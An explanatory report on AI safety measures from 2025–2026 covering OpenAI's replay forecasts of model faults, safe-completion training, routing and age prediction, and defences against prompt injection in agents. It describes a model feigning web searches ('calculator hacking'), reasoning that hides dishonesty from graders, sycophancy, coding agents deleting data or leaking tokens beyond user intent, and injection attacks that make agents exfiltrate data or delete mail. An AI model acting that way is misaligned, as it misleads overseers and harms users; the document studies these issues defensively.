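| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

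In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, 21 times the forecast rate. The forecasts for made-up facts and emotional reliance also got the direction of change wrong.

To compare forecasts, Williams and colleagues gave each one a score:

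score = −[ *K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*) ] / *N*

*N* is the number of real replies checked, *K* the number with the fault, and *p* the predicted rate. The score is lower when the forecast assigns the actual outcome a higher probability. Errors on common faults tend to affect the score most, so a few categories determined the overall result. The simulation's large gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its loss on made-up facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

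The simulation predicted the rate more accurately than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This suggests the simulation is more useful for detecting changes than for measuring stable rates. But a team can't know in advance which faults will change, so it can't use only the forecasts likely to be accurate.

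The simulation did somewhat better in the comparison with difficult prompts, where it was closer for 6 of 9 faults (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues advise against treating this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before the release, which are the closest to what a launch team would have had, weren't significantly better than either alternative.

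Once conversations with GPT-5.4 were available, the team could partly trace its errors by simulating the model on them. Any difference from GPT-5.4's real behaviour then comes from the simulation, not from changes in what users ask. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Had it been perfectly realistic, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. Only another set of forecasts checked against real use could confirm that the fix worked.

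The audit for unknown faults has had only one success, which was retrospective. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new. The team took this as evidence that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that the audit finds any fault that appears at least ten times. That assumption has little support, because the audit's one success was with a relatively common fault.

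### What replay leaves out

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. People who want to misuse a new model may also ask for things that no earlier model could do, and the old conversations won't include those requests. Replay is therefore no substitute for paying people to attack a system, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak classifiers.

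Each simulated conversation stops after one reply, so the method misses how a user and a new model influence each other over time, though early experiments with longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. If the new model would encourage someone's delusion from the first message, the simulation shows only what it does after a more sensible model has written the earlier replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes.

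The ChatGPT study also excluded much of OpenAI's traffic: ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecasts could therefore miss a fault that appears mainly when a company gives the model its own instructions or when someone uploads a long contract.

Tools are also difficult to simulate, because the files, programs and internet services that a coding agent uses may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the company wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from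 that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good result, but the team had full records of the code for these sessions, which it wouldn't have for most outside customers.

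The graders partly depend on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If this continues, a forecast could show less dishonesty only because the grader has become worse at finding it.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Mu and colleagues had used. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use this as a rough check on a company's claims, though the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve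 older OpenAI models.

### Forecasts at real launches

OpenAI has used the method at several launches. In April 2026, it called its forecasts for GPT-5.5 "experimental" and warned that some had significant biases. By July, it considered the method better validated. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol directly with simulations of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would partly cancel out.

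This comparison predicted that the amount of forbidden content would stay about the same on average. Forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. It used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and didn't adjust for multiple comparisons, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

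OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after the model's release because it had since changed the simulation too much. Williams and colleagues call this check an integral part of the method, and without it a forecast is only an internal test result. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks for future releases. A company could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of each version of its simulation until it has checked that version's forecasts.

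For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. It released the model anyway, noting that the behaviour remained rare and advising users to supervise long coding tasks. In September, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks flagged GPT-6 Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

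Staged release still finds problems that tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes first giving a model for long-running tasks to a limited number of internal users. These users encountered new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

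### Would it have caught the GPT-4o fault?

None of the published results cover GPT-4o, so we can only infer whether replay would have caught its sycophancy. In some ways, sycophancy is a good target for replay, because it appeared in ordinary conversations and was common enough for users to notice within days. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 1% to 3%, for example, comparing about 800 replies from each version would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and OpenAI had far more conversations than that.

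But somebody would have had to instruct a grader to look for sycophancy, which isn't among the 20 faults that Williams and colleagues tracked. The closest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs. The simulation predicted that both would become slightly less common with GPT-5.4, but both became more common. The automated audit might have detected the flattery without specific instructions, though a search for misbehaviour could easily miss replies that are merely too enthusiastic. The simulation would also have needed to reproduce ChatGPT's memory of each user, which OpenAI thought had made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

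Replay would therefore probably have caught the fault if it had used a dedicated sycophancy grader, but might have missed it with only the published list of faults. OpenAI would still have had to weigh the forecast against an A/B test in which users liked the update. A measured increase in sycophancy is harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is slightly off, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite forecasts that some faults would increase. To block the April update, the company would also have needed to decide beforehand how much sycophancy was too much.

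## Protecting minors and users in distress (2025–2026)

Many of ChatGPT's hardest cases depend on facts about the user that OpenAI can't check. A question about igniting explosives may come from a fireworks technician, and a despairing message may be a line from a novel. Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI introduced a new way of training models to handle ambiguous requests, a router for emotional conversations, and a classifier that estimates users' ages.

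### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the problem this training was meant to solve. In the paper's example, o3, an earlier reasoning model, worked out the whole circuit when asked for the exact electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but refused in one sentence when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, which a careful attacker can hide.

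In safe-completion training, OpenAI judges the answer instead. OpenAI first gives a reasoning model the written safety policy and has it answer prompts. OpenAI then trains the new model to reproduce the reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. The new model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a subject, and to decline with a reason and alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

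Reinforcement learning follows. For each answer, the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *s* is a safety score from 0 (a severe or definite violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and *h* is a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The table applies the formula to the ignition request, with invented scores.

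| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full circuit, with all values | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| An overview with some of the values | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| No values, but safety standards and other ways to help | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

GPT-5's actual answer resembled the third row. It withheld the numbers, referred the user to fireworks regulations and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards added the scores, so a high helpfulness score could in principle outweigh a violation.

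OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required refusing anything that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a question about car thieves' methods can get a broad overview. Stated intent still counts, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

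To compare the two kinds of training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many other ways as well. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A grader model judged whether each answer was safe and, if it was, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

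In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer. Safety stayed about the same on other requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness improved slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than one point on malicious ones. That last gain is partly due to the scoring scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

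Human reviewers give better evidence on helpfulness. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written each answer or what OpenAI's policy said. In the controlled pair of models, they found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained answer 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers.

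The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 gives a licensed fireworks technician a checklist, whereas o3 would have done the calculation. Researchers elsewhere are working on similar methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make a model's refusals more constructive without changing when it refuses.

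### Switching models mid-conversation

A better-trained model doesn't help people who choose an older one. When GPT-5 became the default, many users demanded GPT-4o back, according to the press report *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. GPT-4o's sycophancy had forced a rollback in April.

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. By contrast, the fallback Anthropic later built into Claude Fable 5 sends flagged requests to a less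 capable model.

By late September, users had noticed that ChatGPT was replacing their chosen model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing the router on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the router worked message by message, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" was a much broader trigger than acute distress. OpenAI had announced the principle in advance, but users in the middle of a conversation had to ask which model was answering. A forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quotes an OpenAI explanation of a "Used GPT-5" note that sometimes appears under rerouted replies.

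Subscribers objected that they were paying for a choice of model that OpenAI could override. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and reported that users could not turn the router off. The complaints continued when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. Users said that venting about work, or fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons, had triggered a switch. Some neurodivergent users said the changes had disrupted a tool they relied on to organise their thoughts. OpenAI replied that it had a lot of feedback to work on. The Decoder cautioned that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, so the thread can't show how most people felt.

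False alarms are likely to be frequent because messages from people in crisis are rare. OpenAI later estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A wrong flag does less harm here than in a filter that blocks answers, because the user still gets a reply. But people who often write about emotions, such as novelists or users who vent to ChatGPT every evening, will be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

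### The October 2025 update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to suicide and self-harm, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and used them to train the model and measure the results.

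To measure the update, the company estimated how often responses in real traffic fell short of its guides and compared that rate with that of the GPT-5 version of 15 August. It had clinicians compare the new model's answers with GPT-4o's on difficult conversations. It also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations in each area. It chose conversations that models were likely to handle badly, so these test scores don't represent ordinary use.

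| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in inadequate responses, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

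The clinicians' ratings show smaller improvements than the estimates from real traffic. They are also weaker evidence for the October update itself, because they compare it with GPT-4o and some of the improvement may have come with the original GPT-5 in August. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, so no grader could match all of them. The automated scores are the most open to doubt, because OpenAI trained the model to follow the same guides that the tests apply.

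Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction in ChatGPT ahead of Adult Mode release* (2026) gave ChatGPT roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so we can't add the figures together. OpenAI's estimates count people whose messages show signs of distress or attachment, whatever the cause, though The Decoder described more than a million people each week as "negatively affected by ChatGPT". OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

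None of these measurements covers what happened to users afterwards. The improvements may not have lasted. Williams and colleagues found that replies encouraging emotional reliance became more common with GPT-5.4, although they may have defined such replies differently.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries", which should help ChatGPT recognise a risk that emerges over many messages. OpenAI said users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries.

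### Estimating who is under 18

After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents claimed in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced plans to predict users' ages. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said the company would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted.

ChatGPT's parental controls let a parent link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. They don't let parents read the conversations. They can only protect a teenager if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts the link.

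Age prediction works without anyone's cooperation. Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, it classifies a person instead of a text, and one error can affect every later conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page also lists the general topics people discuss. The prediction can override a stated date of birth. If the classifier has too little information or isn't confident, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for minors, which limit graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, depictions of self-harm and content promoting unhealthy dieting.

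An adult placed in the under-18 version can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. Verified adults are exempt from further age prediction, but everyone else can be reclassified later, even after using the adult version for months.

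OpenAI began the rollout for consumer accounts on 20 January 2026 everywhere except the EU. It delayed the EU rollout to allow for regional requirements but planned to start there within weeks. Under a separate rule for Italy, Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID. In August 2026, OpenAI combined its restrictions and learning tools in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that people enter it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

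### One error rate, two products

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to an internal figure, OpenAI's system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. According to The Decoder's summary, ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million of them getting the adult version. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, child-safety specialists complained that OpenAI had not published how many minors the system missed or how many adults it wrongly restricted, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*.

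The share of adults misclassified as minors matters just as much to users. Suppose 100 million of 800 million weekly users are minors, and the system catches 88% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults, an invented rate. The under-18 version would then serve 88 million minors and 35 million adults. Unlike a weapons classifier, this system is meant to detect a large group, but it is still error-prone because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can use ChatGPT in much the same way. OpenAI can lower the threshold to catch more minors, but then more adults have to prove their age.

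Whether missing 12% of minors is acceptable depends on what the age prediction controls. If it only turns on teen protections, the minors it misses get the same version of ChatGPT they would have had without it, so catching the other 88% is an improvement. If it also unlocked erotica, those 12 million minors would gain access to content ChatGPT currently refuses to produce.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, a feature known as "adult mode". OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that users whose age it couldn't confirm would get the under-18 version and that adults could prove their age to unlock more. The launch slipped from December to the first quarter of 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's wellbeing advisory council unanimously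 opposed the plan in January, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

In March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors also objected. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the chronology. OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research, so a more accurate age check might not have been enough for the feature to launch. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still reported no release date.

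### An outside test of the teen version

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then ran the same prompts again after ChatGPT for Teens launched, more than 4,000 in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person, although OpenAI's rules for minors now bar it from encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

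The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert within an hour. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that the institute received four alerts, some hours or days late, over several weeks of wider testing. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts.

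OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The institute said it had also tested accounts linked for longer and stood by its findings. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the tests, parents who link accounts because they are worried about their teenager that evening would get no alert in time.

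The delay doesn't explain the institute's other main finding. On 201 prompts that clinical experts had identified as calling for crisis resources, the share of answers naming a crisis hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, and the share offering any medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. With about 200 prompts, the drop in hotline mentions probably isn't chance, though the smaller drop in medical resources easily could be. The cause is uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at the same time.

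Age prediction also failed in this test. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate, but a system meant to catch false birth dates should respond when a user says they are 13. The institute accepts funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, and says it keeps full editorial independence.

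OpenAI published usage figures at about the same time. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and the user paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the chats where a break reminder appeared. Many of these users might have stopped anyway, so OpenAI would need an A/B test to show that the reminder made a difference.

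### Who bears the errors

For child-safety advocates, the system's worst error is to miss a minor. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for children's online safety, told Engadget that OpenAI's earlier restrictions had failed or weakened over time, and that experience with social media showed companies couldn't be trusted to protect children. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe experience. Its test provides independent evidence that the alerts and crisis referrals are unreliable, but it doesn't show that teenagers would be safer without ChatGPT, since some might turn to a chatbot with weaker protections.

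Clinicians contributed to both the favourable and the unfavourable results. OpenAI's clinicians judged whether a response was better than GPT-4o's, while the institute's reviewers, who included child psychiatrists, looked for specific steps such as a referral. A calm, sympathetic answer that names no hotline could therefore do well in OpenAI's assessment but fail the institute's. No outside group has reproduced OpenAI's estimate of a 65–80% reduction; doing so would require access to private conversations.

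Privacy advocates object to the method even when its predictions are correct. To find minors, OpenAI also analyses the behaviour of adults, including those who gave their real date of birth. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to show another company their face or an identity document, and verification may not be available for their account. Biometric Update, a trade publication, described the system as ordinary biometric age verification in camouflage. Parental alerts raise a similar problem for teenagers, who may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect their parents to be alerted. According to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on young people and families, said the company had taken time over new alerts because it had to weigh teenagers' privacy against the severity of the harm.

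Adults placed in the teen version keep their accounts but lose some content and features until they verify their age. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* mentions complaints from such users. Like the complaints about routing, these show that errors happen but not how often. OpenAI had presented age prediction partly as a way to give adults more freedom, but so far it has introduced the age checks without the adult mode that was supposed to follow.

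## Prompt-injection defences and approval prompts for agents (2025–2026)

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can verify their age and get the full version back, but mistakes by agents are often harder to reverse. Agents are AI systems that act for their users, for instance by sending emails, clicking through websites or running commands on a computer. Anthropic keeps an internal log of mistakes by its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent has deleted copies of people's work from a shared code store after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. In each case, it went further than the user wanted while trying to finish the task, although nobody had attacked it.

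In prompt injection, an attacker can also turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The kind of prompt injection that worries agent developers most targets the user, who may never see the hostile text, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

An agent that asks the user to approve every action as a safeguard may ask 50 times an hour. At that rate, it saves little work and people stop reading the requests. Developers therefore want agents that need less supervision, either because the model resists hostile instructions or because the system around it limits the damage when the model follows them.

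### The instruction hierarchy

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave all this text the same authority. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's system prompt the highest priority, followed by the user's messages and then material from websites and tools.

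The team trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. For compatible instructions, it split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed them at different ranks and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting ones, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Another language model, rewarded for confusing the target model, wrote the hostile instructions that the team planted in search results.

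Training improved the model's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% and to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests, a problem Wallace and colleagues expected to fix with more data. They simplified the task by assuming that every instruction from web pages and tools was hostile. That assumption fails when a user asks an agent to follow the installation guide on a website.

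GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but later work still uses the idea of ranking instructions. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five ranks and a training penalty that is larger for more serious violations. It notes that no published method had used more than three or four ranks or tested every pair of ranks against each other.

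### Training Gemini to resist

Google DeepMind measured how well training alone can defend a model against prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025) built artificial conversations in which the user mentioned private information, such as a passport number, and then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation. The email or invitation contained hostile text designed to make Gemini send that information to an attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if Gemini made the correct call to the email or calendar tool.

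Against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every setting. Producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

To train Gemini 2.5, the team used these methods to generate thousands of successful attacks. It then produced a response to each one by adding a warning against revealing private information, and kept only responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Gemini 2.5 learned from these examples and from further reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each method's best attack obtained the passport number. Two methods produce attacks in ordinary language, and the third searches for effective strings of random tokens.

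| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues reported an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points across the six pairs. The drops varied widely. Training nearly eliminated the random-token attacks but hardly affected the best ordinary-language attack on the calendar, a tool the team had deliberately left out of the training data. The tests also used the same three attack methods that had generated the training data, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often.

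Attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model but only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The higher rates in the table come from attack methods that could adapt to Gemini 2.5. Any fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is when a company is deciding whether to launch it, because real attackers change their text until it works.

Training didn't visibly make the model less useful. The trained version of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare answers. But adding the warning to the prompt did far more against the strongest calendar attack, cutting its success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone had a rate of 10.8%. The warning isn't free, because a user may want the agent to give a passport number to an airline. Shi and colleagues also suspected that it worked so well partly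 because their test involved only a single harmful step. They concluded that training is necessary but that no product should rely on it alone. (Google's public products have further safeguards, which these tests left out.)

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that involved Google DeepMind, limits what a model can do if hostile text fools it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, describes how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools, and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

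Suppose a user writes, "Find the total in my plumber's latest invoice and send it to my accountant." The plan might be:

1. Fetch the plumber's latest email.
2. Have the reading model extract the total.
3. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the total to that address.

If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reading model may well try to follow them. But it can't send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding email. It can at most return a wrong total.

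Suppose the user asks the agent to send an insurance certificate to "the address in the plumber's email". The plan is correct, but an attacker who controls the email also controls the address, so separating the two models isn't enough. The tags record that the address came from an email and that only the user may read the certificate, so a policy can block the message before it is sent.

With this protection, the agent completes fewer tasks. If the plumber's address in the same example was genuine, the policy has blocked a legitimate request, and the agent has to give up or ask the user. A request like "do whatever my manager's email asks" is harder to handle, because the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email. The design also doesn't prevent the accountant from receiving a false total, since the user wanted the agent to send the accountant a number.

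Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the design as well suited to companies that can't retrain a model but need control over where their data goes. It also notes that the plans use a restricted form of Python, a programming language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

### What reached Chrome

In December 2025, Google described the safeguards for the Gemini agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that CaMeL partly inspired one of them, the User Alignment Critic. The critic is a separate Gemini model that checks each action the agent proposes against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the agent has to plan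 again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

Chrome's design keeps the component that makes the final decision separate from untrusted text, as CaMeL does, but drops much of the rest of CaMeL's design. Chrome's planning model reads web pages and chooses each step as it goes. A browsing agent generally has to work this way because it can't plan its steps through a website it hasn't seen, but this lets hostile text influence the plan. The critic is also a language model that makes a judgement, whereas CaMeL applies fixed rules to tagged data. An attack that gets the agent to propose a plausible but harmful action might therefore get past the critic.

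Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. In the full design, a gate that isn't exposed to web content sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. If a recipe site is read-only and a supermarket site isn't, the agent can copy a shopping list from the recipe site to the supermarket but can't post the user's data on the recipe site. The first release used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker explained that Google couldn't get the balance right without seeing how the limits affected real tasks.

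Other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. Web addresses written by the model must match known public ones, because an attacker could otherwise make it put private data in an address. The agent asks the user before opening sites on a sensitive list, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to stop before making a purchase or sending a message, though recognising these actions can require a model. A classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the planning model works.

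Parker did not report how often attacks succeed or how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate tasks. Google offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. The critic has remained part of the design, and Google Cloud later described it as a gatekeeper for Chrome's "auto browse" feature.

### Claude's browser extension

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a pilot of the company's browser agent in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, chosen from a waiting list. Anthropic asked for people whose work wasn't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Users decided which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked for approval before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some categories of site entirely, including financial services, adult content and pirated material.

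Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with most confirmations switched off. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email disguised as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails. The safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four attack types that exploit parts of a page people can't easily see.

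Anthropic acknowledged that an agent that falls for one attack in nine isn't ready for the public. The pilot let the company learn from real websites and requests while limiting the number of people exposed to the risk. Anthropic then widened access in steps.

| Date | Who had access | Attack success Anthropic reported with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
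| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| December 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise plans too | No new figure |
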